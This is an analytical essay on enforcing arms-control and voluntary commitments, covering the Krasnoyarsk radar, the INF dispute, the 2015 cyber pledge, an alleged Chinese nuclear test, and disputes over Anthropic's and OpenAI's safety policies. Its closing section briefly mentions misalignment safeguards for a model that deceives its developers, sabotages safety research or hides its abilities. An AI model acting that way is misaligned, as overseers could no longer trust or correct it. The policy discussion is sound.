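Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, report that Soviet officials had expected the United States to find the radar quickly. According to Russian accounts, a legal site further north would have required building on permafrost at much greater expense, and the officials thought Washington would treat the cheaper site as a technical violation. In terms of the deterrence formula, they put the chance of detection near 100% but expected little loss, so better satellites would not have deterred them.

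The United States demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, and it held to this for six years. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), it ruled out even a complete halt to construction as a solution. It also said that it could conclude no new treaty on strategic arms or on defence and space while the radar stood. Soviet leaders meanwhile offered one bargain after another:

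- From 1985 they proposed to stop work on the radar if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and Britain.
- In November 1987 six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, signed an internal memorandum, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. As a "last resort", it suggested dismantling the radar's equipment if both sides promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.
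- In July 1988 Moscow made a similar offer publicly, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported.
- That September Mikhail Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international space centre.
- In September 1989 he agreed to dismantle it without conditions.

The following month Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He said the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth. Koch and colleagues find this hard to believe, given the memorandum he had signed two years earlier. The story nevertheless let Gorbachev's government blame the military and earlier governments, which made the admission less embarrassing.

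Reputation among third parties seems to have mattered little. America's NATO allies agreed that the radar was illegal but were unimpressed by the American claim that it was part of a plan for nationwide defence. Washington's own view of Moscow mattered more. A government has good reason to hesitate over a new arms treaty with a party that is breaking an old one, even if it bears no grudge. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), a State Department official said that the more candid the Soviet government was about such matters, the more confidence Washington could have in it. Shevardnadze had similar concerns, and said in another part of his speech to parliament that to belong to the civilised world "we must consider how our actions and words are perceived" (Shevardnadze (1989), in *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*).

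He also gave more material reasons. Dismantling the unfinished radar would save the ABM Treaty, open the way to a treaty on strategic arms, and give Moscow the right to press its own complaint about the radars in Greenland and Britain. Saving the ABM Treaty was probably important because the Soviet violation had helped President Reagan argue for an American missile defence, which the Soviet Union feared, as The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted.

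Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American firmness and put Gorbachev's arrival second, but the order could well be the reverse. The same demand had no effect on Gorbachev's two predecessors, who cared less about relations with Washington. His arrival raised V, the value of the cooperation at risk, because he wanted treaties that would let him spend less on the military. American firmness was also uneven. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance "an essential prerequisite" for future agreements, and nine months later he signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing.

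The United States also kept the ABM Treaty in force. A *material breach* is a violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose, and under international law it entitles the other side to suspend or end the treaty. The office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to declare a material breach in 1988, but the State Department objected. Reagan never declared one, and wrote in his diary two days before leaving office that there was no time, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. If he had ended the treaty, Moscow would have had much less reason to dismantle the radar, because there would have been no treaty to save.

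### The INF accusation

In the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis* (2019). The United States began asking Russia about a suspicious cruise missile in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014, but did not name the missile or describe the evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The United States confirmed the missile's Russian name, 9M729, only in December 2017. It waited another year to explain the violation in any detail, according to The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018).

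Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, explained how Russia had done it. The treaty allowed missiles intended for ships or aircraft to be tested from a fixed launcher to ranges beyond 500 km. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test looked legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* says that Russia acknowledged the missile existed only after the United States had published its name, and then claimed that its range was legal. Russia also kept asking for more information, which Coats took as an attempt to learn how the United States had detected the tests. This was an example of the disclosure dilemma, and for four years outsiders had little evidence to judge.

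Russia countered with accusations about American armed drones, target missiles and launchers in Romania. In January 2019 it offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that the Romanian launchers could not fire cruise missiles. Washington replied that Russia had to destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. This demand was as firm as the one over Krasnoyarsk but it failed, which suggests that firmness alone was not enough in the earlier case either.

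The two governments valued the treaties differently. Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, describes Russia's growing dislike of the INF Treaty in *Arms Control* (2021), a paper for CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington. Russian ministers complained about the treaty from 2005 because China, Pakistan and Iran could build missiles that Russia could not. In 2007 the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, refused to help Russia discard it. Edelman thinks Russia decided to cheat in about 2008. Dan Coats, a former US director of national intelligence, believed Russia wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while quietly building the missiles itself.

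If that is right, exposure threatened Russia mainly with the loss of American restraint. That loss mattered, but it also freed Russia from a rule it disliked. Damage to Russia's reputation added little to the threat, because the public accusation came four months after Russia had seized Crimea, when Western governments already trusted its promises less. The United States announced diplomatic, military and economic measures in 2017, but none of them persuaded Russia to give up a missile it had already deployed.

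Woolf (2019), in *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, reports that two members of Congress, Adam Smith and Jim Cooper, objected that leaving the treaty would give Russia a "free pass for violating" it. Edelman answers that it made no sense for only one of the two countries under the limits to observe them. This is a strong reason for ending a one-sided restraint, especially with China outside the treaty, but the United States could also have responded militarily without leaving. Some analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2020) thought that it could deploy more missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty had never limited. After August 2019, Russia was bound only by its own conditional moratorium.

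### The 2015 cyber pledge

In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. The officers were unlikely to face trial, so the charges did little material harm, but the indictment attached names and details to an accusation that China had always denied. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from their thefts. The Washington Post reported in late August that his administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese firms. President Xi Jinping, who was due in Washington within weeks, sent a senior security official ahead for urgent talks.

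On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, so China could have stolen the American government's personnel records, for example, without breaking it.

The best-known measurement is *Red Line Drawn*, published in June 2016 by the American security firm FireEye. It counted 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. The monthly number fell by about 90% in two years, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and 13 of the groups broke into company networks after the pledge. Another firm, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions at seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in its first three weeks.

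FireEye mentioned several possible causes besides American pressure. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking companies for private profit. Hacking also seems to have moved from the army to China's civilian intelligence service, which was harder to catch. If so, the recorded number of intrusions fell partly because FireEye missed more of them.

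The threat of sanctions is the most likely explanation for the pledge, because the talks came within days of the report about it. Reputation probably contributed too, since sanctions on the eve of a state visit would have embarrassed Xi. The earlier fall in intrusions began soon after the indictments and before any serious threat of sanctions, as one would expect if exposure had worked. But Xi's reforms could explain it equally well, so it is only weak evidence that reputation mattered.

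In December 2018 the United States indicted two hackers, alleging that they had worked with Chinese intelligence to steal from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. American officials said they were concerned that the campaign violated the 2015 pledge. Britain and other allies joined the criticism, and China denied the charge. According to the indictment, part of the campaign had begun in 2014, so China may never have stopped completely. By the time of the indictment, the United States had also imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly because of cyber-theft. Once a government has carried out a threat, even partly for other reasons, the other side has less to gain by keeping the promise that had averted it.

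### Defining repair in advance

A violator is more likely to return to compliance if it knows what the other parties will accept. The parties can write this into the commitment before anyone breaches it, specifying what a violator must admit, correct and prove, and when cooperation will resume.

The Krasnoyarsk dispute shows the value of defining correction precisely. In 1988 Soviet negotiators asked whether removing only the transmitting antenna would be enough, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. Nitze and Timbie, in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to the U.S. Secretary of State that September, had worked out an answer from the treaty's purpose. The site must no longer be able to give early warning, and rebuilding the radar must take as long as the 1972 negotiators had expected. By that standard, the Soviet Union had to destroy both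 antennas and the two buildings that held them, but it might keep the power supply and other support buildings.

Undoing the violation took several years. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the first signs of dismantling in May 1990, seven months after the admission. Washington had already decided to let the strategic arms treaty go ahead if Moscow accepted the American terms and made "reasonable progress". The presidents signed that treaty in July 1991. The Senate kept some leverage by announcing that it would consider the state of the radar before approving the treaty. In 1992 the United States agreed in principle that Russia could turn the remains into a furniture factory. By early 1993 the receiver building was down from 19 storeys to five.

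For a voluntary commitment, take the rewritten AI pledge that let no more than 50 people copy a model's weights. Suppose the auditor finds that 63 people could do so. The pledge might include these terms, with illustrative numbers:

| Element | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Admission | Within 14 days, publish how many people had access, for how long, and which clause this broke. It need not blame anyone or explain its motives. |
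| Correction | Within 30 days, reduce the number to 50 and check whether any of the others copied the weights. |
| Proof | Let the auditor examine every log for the next three months, not just one month chosen by lottery. The auditor publishes the result. |
| Resumption | The other companies start sharing research with it again six months after the auditor confirms the correction. |

The waiting period should start when the auditor confirms the correction. If it started at exposure, the company could wait for it to end without correcting anything.

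The admission should be narrow because a violator that is willing to correct its conduct may refuse if it must also make a full confession. China accepted the 2015 pledge without admitting that it had stolen anything. But without an admission, the parties may still disagree about what the promise forbids, and the same dispute can return. The violator can settle this point with the least embarrassment by stating that certain conduct happened and that the text ruled it out.

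Some breaches, such as testing a nuclear weapon or acquiring stolen designs, cannot be undone. The terms for regaining good standing then have to offer a substitute for undoing the breach, such as compensation or years of closer inspection, and the wait should be longer because the violator keeps its gain.

### When forgiveness is too cheap

A party that expects quick forgiveness may treat the penalty as a price worth paying. The missile example shows how long the others should wait. Keeping the missiles was worth 100 to the government, or 10 a year indefinitely when a loss next year counts for 0.9 of one today. Exposure was 80% likely and would cost it 18 a year in lost cooperation. Suppose that an exposed government removes the missiles after three years. It has then gained only about 27, and its expected gain from cheating, allowing for the chance that nobody finds out, is about 42. Whether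 cheating pays depends on how long the others wait after the missiles are gone:

| Wait after correction | Expected gain | Expected loss | Deters the breach? | Would an exposed government correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 25 | No | Yes |
| Two years | 42 | 45 | Yes | Yes |
| Five years | 42 | 68 | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation never resumes | 100 | 130 | Yes | No |

If cooperation resumes immediately, a government gains by cheating. If it never resumes, the threat is at its strongest, but an exposed government loses 18 a year whatever it does and may as well keep the missiles. It would also do better to keep them if the wait were six years or more. In this example, the useful range for the wait is two to five years. Even permanent exclusion won't deter a government that wrongly believes nobody can see its missiles, and only a rule that lets cooperation resume gives that government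 a reason to remove them once they are exposed.

A second breach should bring a longer wait, for instance double the first. Otherwise a party could breach, repair and breach again, with the same wait each time. Those who set the terms may miss the cooperation, as the oil producers in Downs and Jones's example did, but they should not shorten the wait for that reason. They can reduce the temptation by restoring cooperation in stages, beginning with whatever they need most.

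No agreement can fix when others will trust the violator again. Outsiders never signed the repair terms, and even the signatories may resume cooperation while expecting another breach. In the earlier example, a breach lowered observers' confidence that a partner was reliable from 90% to 50%. If the partner then kept a promise that was equally tempting to break, which reliable parties keep 90% of the time and unreliable ones 10%, confidence would return to 90%. If it kept an easy promise, which reliable parties keep 99% of the time and unreliable ones 95%, confidence would rise only to 51%. A violator that wants to be trusted again should therefore choose a form of repair that requires a sacrifice, as the Soviet Union did when it tore down a radar that had cost many millions of roubles.

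## The accusation that China broke the nuclear-test moratorium

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon in June 2020. No treaty in force bans underground nuclear tests outright, so the charge could harm China mainly by making other governments trust it less, or by giving the United States a reason to test too.

### A halt without a treaty in force

The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests before stopping in 1992, and China 45 before stopping in 1996. That year both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. By February 2026, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it, according to Floyd (2026), who heads the CTBTO, the organisation that monitors testing. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine have not, including the United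 States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The nuclear powers that have stopped testing are keeping their own voluntary pledges. The American halt began with an act of Congress in October 1992. That law barred tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, so American restraint now depends on policy alone. China also calls its halt voluntary. Under international law, a country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it, as China has with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, should not defeat the treaty's purpose. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory. But nobody can demand an inspection until the treaty takes effect.

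### A clear rule that outsiders can hardly check

The treaty sets no minimum size for a nuclear explosion. Its signatories read it as a *zero-yield standard*, which forbids any growing nuclear chain reaction, however little energy it releases. When an atom of plutonium splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction is supercritical if each round of splitting is larger than the last, and subcritical if each round is smaller, so that it dies out. The United States regularly sets off explosives around small amounts of plutonium in tunnels in Nevada but keeps the reaction subcritical, as NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* describes. In 2019, after reports of small secret tests, a group of senior figures who advise the CTBTO stressed that all signatories share the zero-yield reading (CTBTO, 2019).

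The promise is therefore clearer than most voluntary commitments, but it forbids explosions far smaller than outsiders can detect. A barely supercritical test may release less energy than the ordinary explosives that start it. The CTBTO's monitoring network can identify explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. It can detect smaller ones at some known test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with records of old explosions. Liang cites two experts at an American weapons laboratory who put the limit there at a few tonnes or less.

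A state can also muffle a test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, a method called *decoupling*. The rock then shakes as if the explosion had been much smaller. Liang reports estimates from the US National Academies of Sciences that a cavity in hard rock reduces the apparent size 20 to 40 times, and that the best result on record, in salt, was 70 times. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, gives a factor of 5 to 10 for long cavities similar to tunnels. These factors imply the following:

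| Actual explosion | Apparent size in a tunnel-like cavity | In a large cavity in hard rock | In salt, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 10–20 tonnes | 2.5–5 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes |
| 500 tonnes | 50–100 tonnes | 12.5–25 tonnes | 7 tonnes |
| 1,000 tonnes | 100–200 tonnes | 25–50 tonnes | 14 tonnes |

Decoupling is difficult, though. Hiding a 1,000-tonne explosion takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and in hard rock radioactive vapour may escape through cracks and reveal the test. China's known underground tests at Lop Nur, its test site in the western desert, took place in granite and similar rock. The tester also can't be sure beforehand how well the cavity will muffle the explosion.

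Small nuclear tests can still be useful. According to the National Academies, explosions below 100 tonnes help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 and 1,000 tonnes can help improve warhead designs. China has an obvious motive to test because it has far less test data than the United States and has roughly tripled its arsenal since 2019, to about 600 warheads.

### The charge and the proof

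Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation on 6 February at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. In his speech, which the forum circulated as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, he said China had conducted "nuclear explosive tests, including preparing for tests" with yields of hundreds of tonnes. He gave one date, 22 June 2020, and said the Chinese army had used decoupling because it knew it was violating its commitments. The wording combines a claim that China tested with a claim that it prepared to test. Preparing for a test does not break a promise not to test, and DiNanno did not say how large the 2020 explosion had been.

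Washington had never accused China so directly. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns", although it thought China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before.

The CTBTO responded within hours. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), Floyd said that the network had detected no event on that day "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". This does not refute the accusation, because the network can identify explosions only above about 500 tonnes and could easily miss a smaller or muffled one.

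On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a shock of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. The station is about 720 km from Lop Nur. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" and ruled out a mining blast, according to The Annapurna Express' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, which relayed a Reuters report. In a second statement the same day, Floyd said the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but that nobody could establish their cause with confidence from its data alone.

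Seismologists can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by the seismic waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards and mainly produces compressional waves, while an earthquake slides rock along a fault and produces more shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the pattern of an explosion in the Kazakh record. But its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural earthquake remained possible. If it was an explosion, he thought its yield was perhaps tens of tonnes of TNT, or hundreds of tonnes or more if China had muffled it.

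The location is uncertain too. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) notes that both of Floyd's events lie more than 100 km from the former test site. By his coordinates, they are about 60 km apart, which fits poorly with the "singular explosion" that Yeaw described. Neither distance rules out a Chinese test, because analysts can locate such weak signals only roughly.

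Kitov's study shows how common small events are in the region. He took 76 well-recorded past events from an area about 750 km across that includes Lop Nur, and had a computer search the network's data from 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals of similar shape. It found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, whereas the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin listed only one. Twenty fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggested to Kitov that most came from open-pit mines and other industry. The alleged test took place during those hours, so it could have been an ordinary blast, but a government hiding a test might also choose a time when mines were blasting. No analyst had checked the computer's list, and Kitov did not identify any event as a test.

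Even proof of an explosion would not prove a breach, because chemical and nuclear explosions of the same size produce much the same seismic waves. To tell them apart, the United States would need radioactive traces or intelligence from inside the Chinese programme. DiNanno's claim about why the army hid the test can't have come from a seismic record, so he was relying either on such intelligence or on a guess. Yeaw declined to say whether the government had more than the seismic readings. A former senior official told CNN that the government had declassified information about the test, but the details Yeaw released were nearly all seismic. Washington may have been protecting a source, the dilemma that Carnegie and Carson describe, but as a result others cannot check the most important part of the charge, that the explosion was nuclear.

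Some indirect evidence supports the US accusation. Kurdistan24's *U.S. Alleges China Conducted Secret Nuclear Test*, relaying the Washington Post, quotes a satellite-imagery analyst who said that people had already suspected a test in the tunnels at Lop Nur around 2020. His team has seen new tunnels and large boreholes there since. This makes it more likely that China tests in secret, but none of it concerns the morning of 22 June. The public evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect an explosion, but much weaker grounds to suspect a nuclear one.

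China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *China* (2026), the ministry also saw the charge as a political manoeuvre to seek "nuclear hegemony". The ministry urged the United States to renew the moratorium commitment that the five recognised nuclear powers share.

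### The venue, the accuser and the audience

Raising the charge at the Conference on Disarmament publicized it, but the conference had no means of investigating it. A government would normally ask privately first, but Washington had few good opportunities to do so because China had suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The five powers still met at expert level, most recently in Cairo in December 2025. The CTBTO, whose station had recorded the signal, was the obvious trusted body to investigate. But it could not send inspectors to Lop Nur, partly because neither the United States nor China had ratified the treaty that would have allowed it.

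The accusation's timing and context also gave others reason to question American motives. DiNanno made it the day after New START expired, in a speech that argued for a new treaty including China. He used it to explain why President Trump had ordered nuclear tests. Terman argues that observers discount a rival's accusations anyway. The United States also stood to gain leverage in negotiations and a justification for its own testing.

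No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge by 17 February, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a commentary from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM. Some governments may have believed it and kept quiet, since most of them trade heavily with China. But a reputational sanction requires them to treat China differently, and there is little sign that any did. The United States, which made the charge, did not do so either. Trump met Xi Jinping in September and again in November, when they signed a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin.

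Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the charge was so specific that Beijing would find it hard to avoid explaining itself. In public, Beijing issued only a flat denial. That denial would have been harder to maintain if an independent body had confirmed that the event was nuclear, but the CTBTO and NORSAR had both said they could not do so.

### What Washington has ordered and done

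On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the Department of War, as his administration calls the Pentagon, "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast recorded days later, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that the Department of Energy tests warheads, not the Pentagon. It uses many methods that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests and others missile flights, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not make clear which he meant.

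In his speech, DiNanno said that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests "in violation of their respective moratoria", and recalled earlier American findings that Russia had carried out supercritical tests. On this reading, testing "on an equal basis" would mean very small nuclear explosions. However, this is one official's interpretation of Trump's instruction, and DiNanno did not announce a test.

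News reports conflict about the instruction. Kurdistan24 dates it to December and calls it a formal resumption of testing, while NPR wrote in February that the United States was considering a return to testing. The original instruction must have come before December, because Lewis and Stein were already discussing it on 3 November. Kurdistan24 also misreports DiNanno's speech, in which he blamed the growth of China's arsenal on New START's limits on American and Russian forces, not on the testing moratorium. His phrase "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint" referred to the expiry of that treaty.

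None of these accounts cites a written order for an explosive test. What the United States is known to have done falls short of one:

| Date | Activity | Nuclear explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| Over many years | Subcritical experiments with plutonium in Nevada | No, the reaction dies out |
| 30 September 2026 | Explosion of chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel | No |
| 17 November 2026 | Flight of an unarmed Minuteman III missile | No |

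The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026) reports that the September explosion was meant to help detect decoupled tests, the kind China allegedly carried out. The experimenters added radioactive tracers to the explosives and will use the data to improve their detection models. The Air Force had scheduled the missile flight years in advance, according to UA.News' *US tests missile ahead of President Trump's visit to China*. China launched a missile from a submarine at about the same time. The moratorium does not cover either launch.

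The United States therefore appears to have kept its promise not to test since 1992, but it has not clearly withdrawn from the moratorium or reaffirmed it, so others are unsure whether the promise still stands. A Chinese planner deciding whether to prepare for renewed testing would have to allow for both possibilities.

### Talks about monitoring

On 25 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had been "quietly holding talks with China" about its arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). Kommersant's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of the report, says the officials met on the sidelines of conferences in Geneva, New York and Casablanca and pressed China to answer the accusation. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美据报私下探讨核武问题 消息指双方下月继续跟进*, a Singaporean summary, says the United States had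 begun to emphasise new ways of checking compliance. Experts have suggested placing seismic instruments in or around test sites and radiation detectors inside them.

An agreement to install such sensors at declared test sites would supply the supporting promise that the moratorium lacks. A seismometer a few kilometres away can record shocks far too weak for stations in Kazakhstan to detect, and a radiation detector can help distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. If all five recognised nuclear powers adopted the measures, China could accept them without seeming to admit anything. The sensors would not catch a test at an undeclared site. China may refuse in any case. Jonathan Czin, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, says Chinese officials regard arms-control talks with Washington as a trap.

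CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, published in October, suggests that China has shown some interest in such visits. According to one of its sources, Chinese officials first raised the idea. The two sides had discussed weapons laboratories, and the United States was willing to talk about test sites as well. But the discussions were informal, and Trump and Xi did not mention site visits when they met in September.

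At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Croucher's summary of the agreement lists a vow against nuclear war and points about the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts, but does not mention testing (*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). The next day, Trump said that China was building nuclear weapons at a "hot and heavy" pace and would catch up within ten years (Tang, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, 2026).

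China's conduct has therefore changed only slightly, if at all. It has publicly restated its moratorium and may have privately suggested visits. Nobody outside China can tell whether it was carrying out small tests or, if it was, whether it has stopped. Fear for its reputation is only one possible reason for the talks. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Trump had threatened to resume American testing unless China and Russia stopped theirs. China might respond to this threat of reciprocity even if no other government believed the accusation.

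One weakness of the threat is that China, which has conducted only 45 tests, would learn much more from each new test than the United States would. Experts interviewed for a Defense News article (Losey 2025, *Experts*) expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, and to use the chance to catch up.

### Defending the norm or preparing to leave it

Those who think the accusation defended the moratorium can argue that, if American officials believed China was testing, silence would have let China continue at no risk while the United States complied alone. American officials named a date and a method, which led China to repeat its promise publicly, and within months the two governments were reportedly discussing how to check it. DiNanno told the Geneva conference that he wanted to "restore responsible behavior when it comes to nuclear testing". The September experiment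 also fits this account, since a government that wanted only an excuse would have little reason to improve its ability to detect small tests.

China's foreign ministry says the charge prepares the way for American tests. DiNanno's speech gives this view some support, because he used the charge to explain an instruction to test that Trump had already given. The evidence was also more than five years old and too weak for independent experts to confirm the charge. The Arms Control Association notes that the Trump administration has opposed the test-ban treaty, which would allow the inspections needed to settle the dispute. The association's director, Daryl Kimball, argues that the United States has no technical need to answer such charges by testing, and that other nuclear-armed states would follow if it did. In February he recommended that the United States hold technical talks on voluntary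 monitoring instead, and it seems to have done roughly that.

American conduct up to November fits the first view better. The United States had held no explosive test and was exploring measures that would subject its Nevada site to the same scrutiny as Lop Nur. But the lack of a test is fairly weak evidence, because preparing one underground can take many months. Whatever DiNanno intended, any future president who wants to test will still be able to use the charge to argue that China broke the moratorium first.

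China could probe American intentions by offering to accept sensors at Lop Nur if the United States accepts them in Nevada. An American refusal would suggest that Washington values its freedom to test more than proof of Chinese compliance. The United States could clarify its position by promising to hold no supercritical test while monitoring talks continue. It would give up very little, and China would find it harder to dismiss the accusation as a pretext for American testing.

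## What exposure has done to AI companies

Governments that suspected China of secret nuclear tests had few ways to respond. An AI company faces more parties that could punish it for breaking a promise. Customers can buy elsewhere, staff can leave or speak out, investors can withhold money, legislators can replace the promise with a law, and courts can order changes. Competitors can publicise the breach and take the customers who leave. Since 2025, journalists, watchdog groups and state officials have accused Anthropic and OpenAI of abandoning or breaking safety promises. The accusations against Anthropic mostly concern revisions to its promises, while OpenAI disputes that it broke any.

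### Anthropic rewrites its policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an if-then commitment that sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at each higher level. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately and promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". Keeping that promise would have meant setting the rules for ASL-4 before it had an ASL-4 model to sell.

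In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. The same day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to a revision of October 2024. Anthropic later added that its policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the new policy did not contain the "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had also promised in 2023.

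This was a revision rather than a breach, because Anthropic removed the promise seven months before it released an ASL-3 model. The difference was small for anyone who had relied on the promise, which was useful only if it still applied when the first such model arrived. Anthropic also gave poor notice of the removal. The main list of changes on its website did not mention it, so readers had to find it in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page.

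Anthropic's spokesperson denied that the company could change the policy at any time. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold itself accountable. This procedure may prevent careless changes, but it does not give outsiders time to object.

Obsolete's second charge is easier to check because it concerns a number and a date, which leave less room for argument than a commitment to "define ASL-4". According to company documents cited by TIME, the trust was to appoint three of five directors by November 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic's website listed only four directors, though that doesn't show how many the trust had appointed.

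Another revision of the policy, larger and much more visible, took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

According to the argument from competition, a careful developer who stops alone does little good, because others will build the dangerous model anyway and the careful developer will have less influence over how they do it. This is a serious argument if competitors are close behind and would not stop too. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023 and made the pledge conditional from the start.

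The new condition also removes the pledge when it would matter most, because a company loses far more by pausing when a competitor is close behind. Keeping the easier promise would earn Anthropic little trust. Observers now have to judge how large its lead is as well as whether its safeguards are adequate. But a company that openly says it won't pause alone at least keeps others from relying on a promise it might break.

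There is little sign that the change hurt Anthropic much. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Investors also kept putting money in. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, an August report found that California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic may still have lost some customers or recruits, because such growth would hide a modest loss.

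Downs and Jones's theory offers a likely explanation. Most customers were buying a tool for writing code or answering questions, and the end of the pause pledge gave them no reason to expect a worse one.

### The safeguards missing from GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI was accused of breaking its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets safeguards according to a model's dangerous capabilities. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first the company rated "High" for cybersecurity, meaning it might help people do serious harm by hacking.

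The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required safeguards against *misalignment*, meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune).

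OpenAI had applied other safeguards. Its *Cyber Safety* describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and using monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These safeguards protect against people who misuse the model, but the dispute was about a model that might misbehave on its own.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were required only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

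This defence has two weaknesses. OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model, so outsiders learned about the condition only when the company was already relying on it. The Midas Project reasonably argues that even if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

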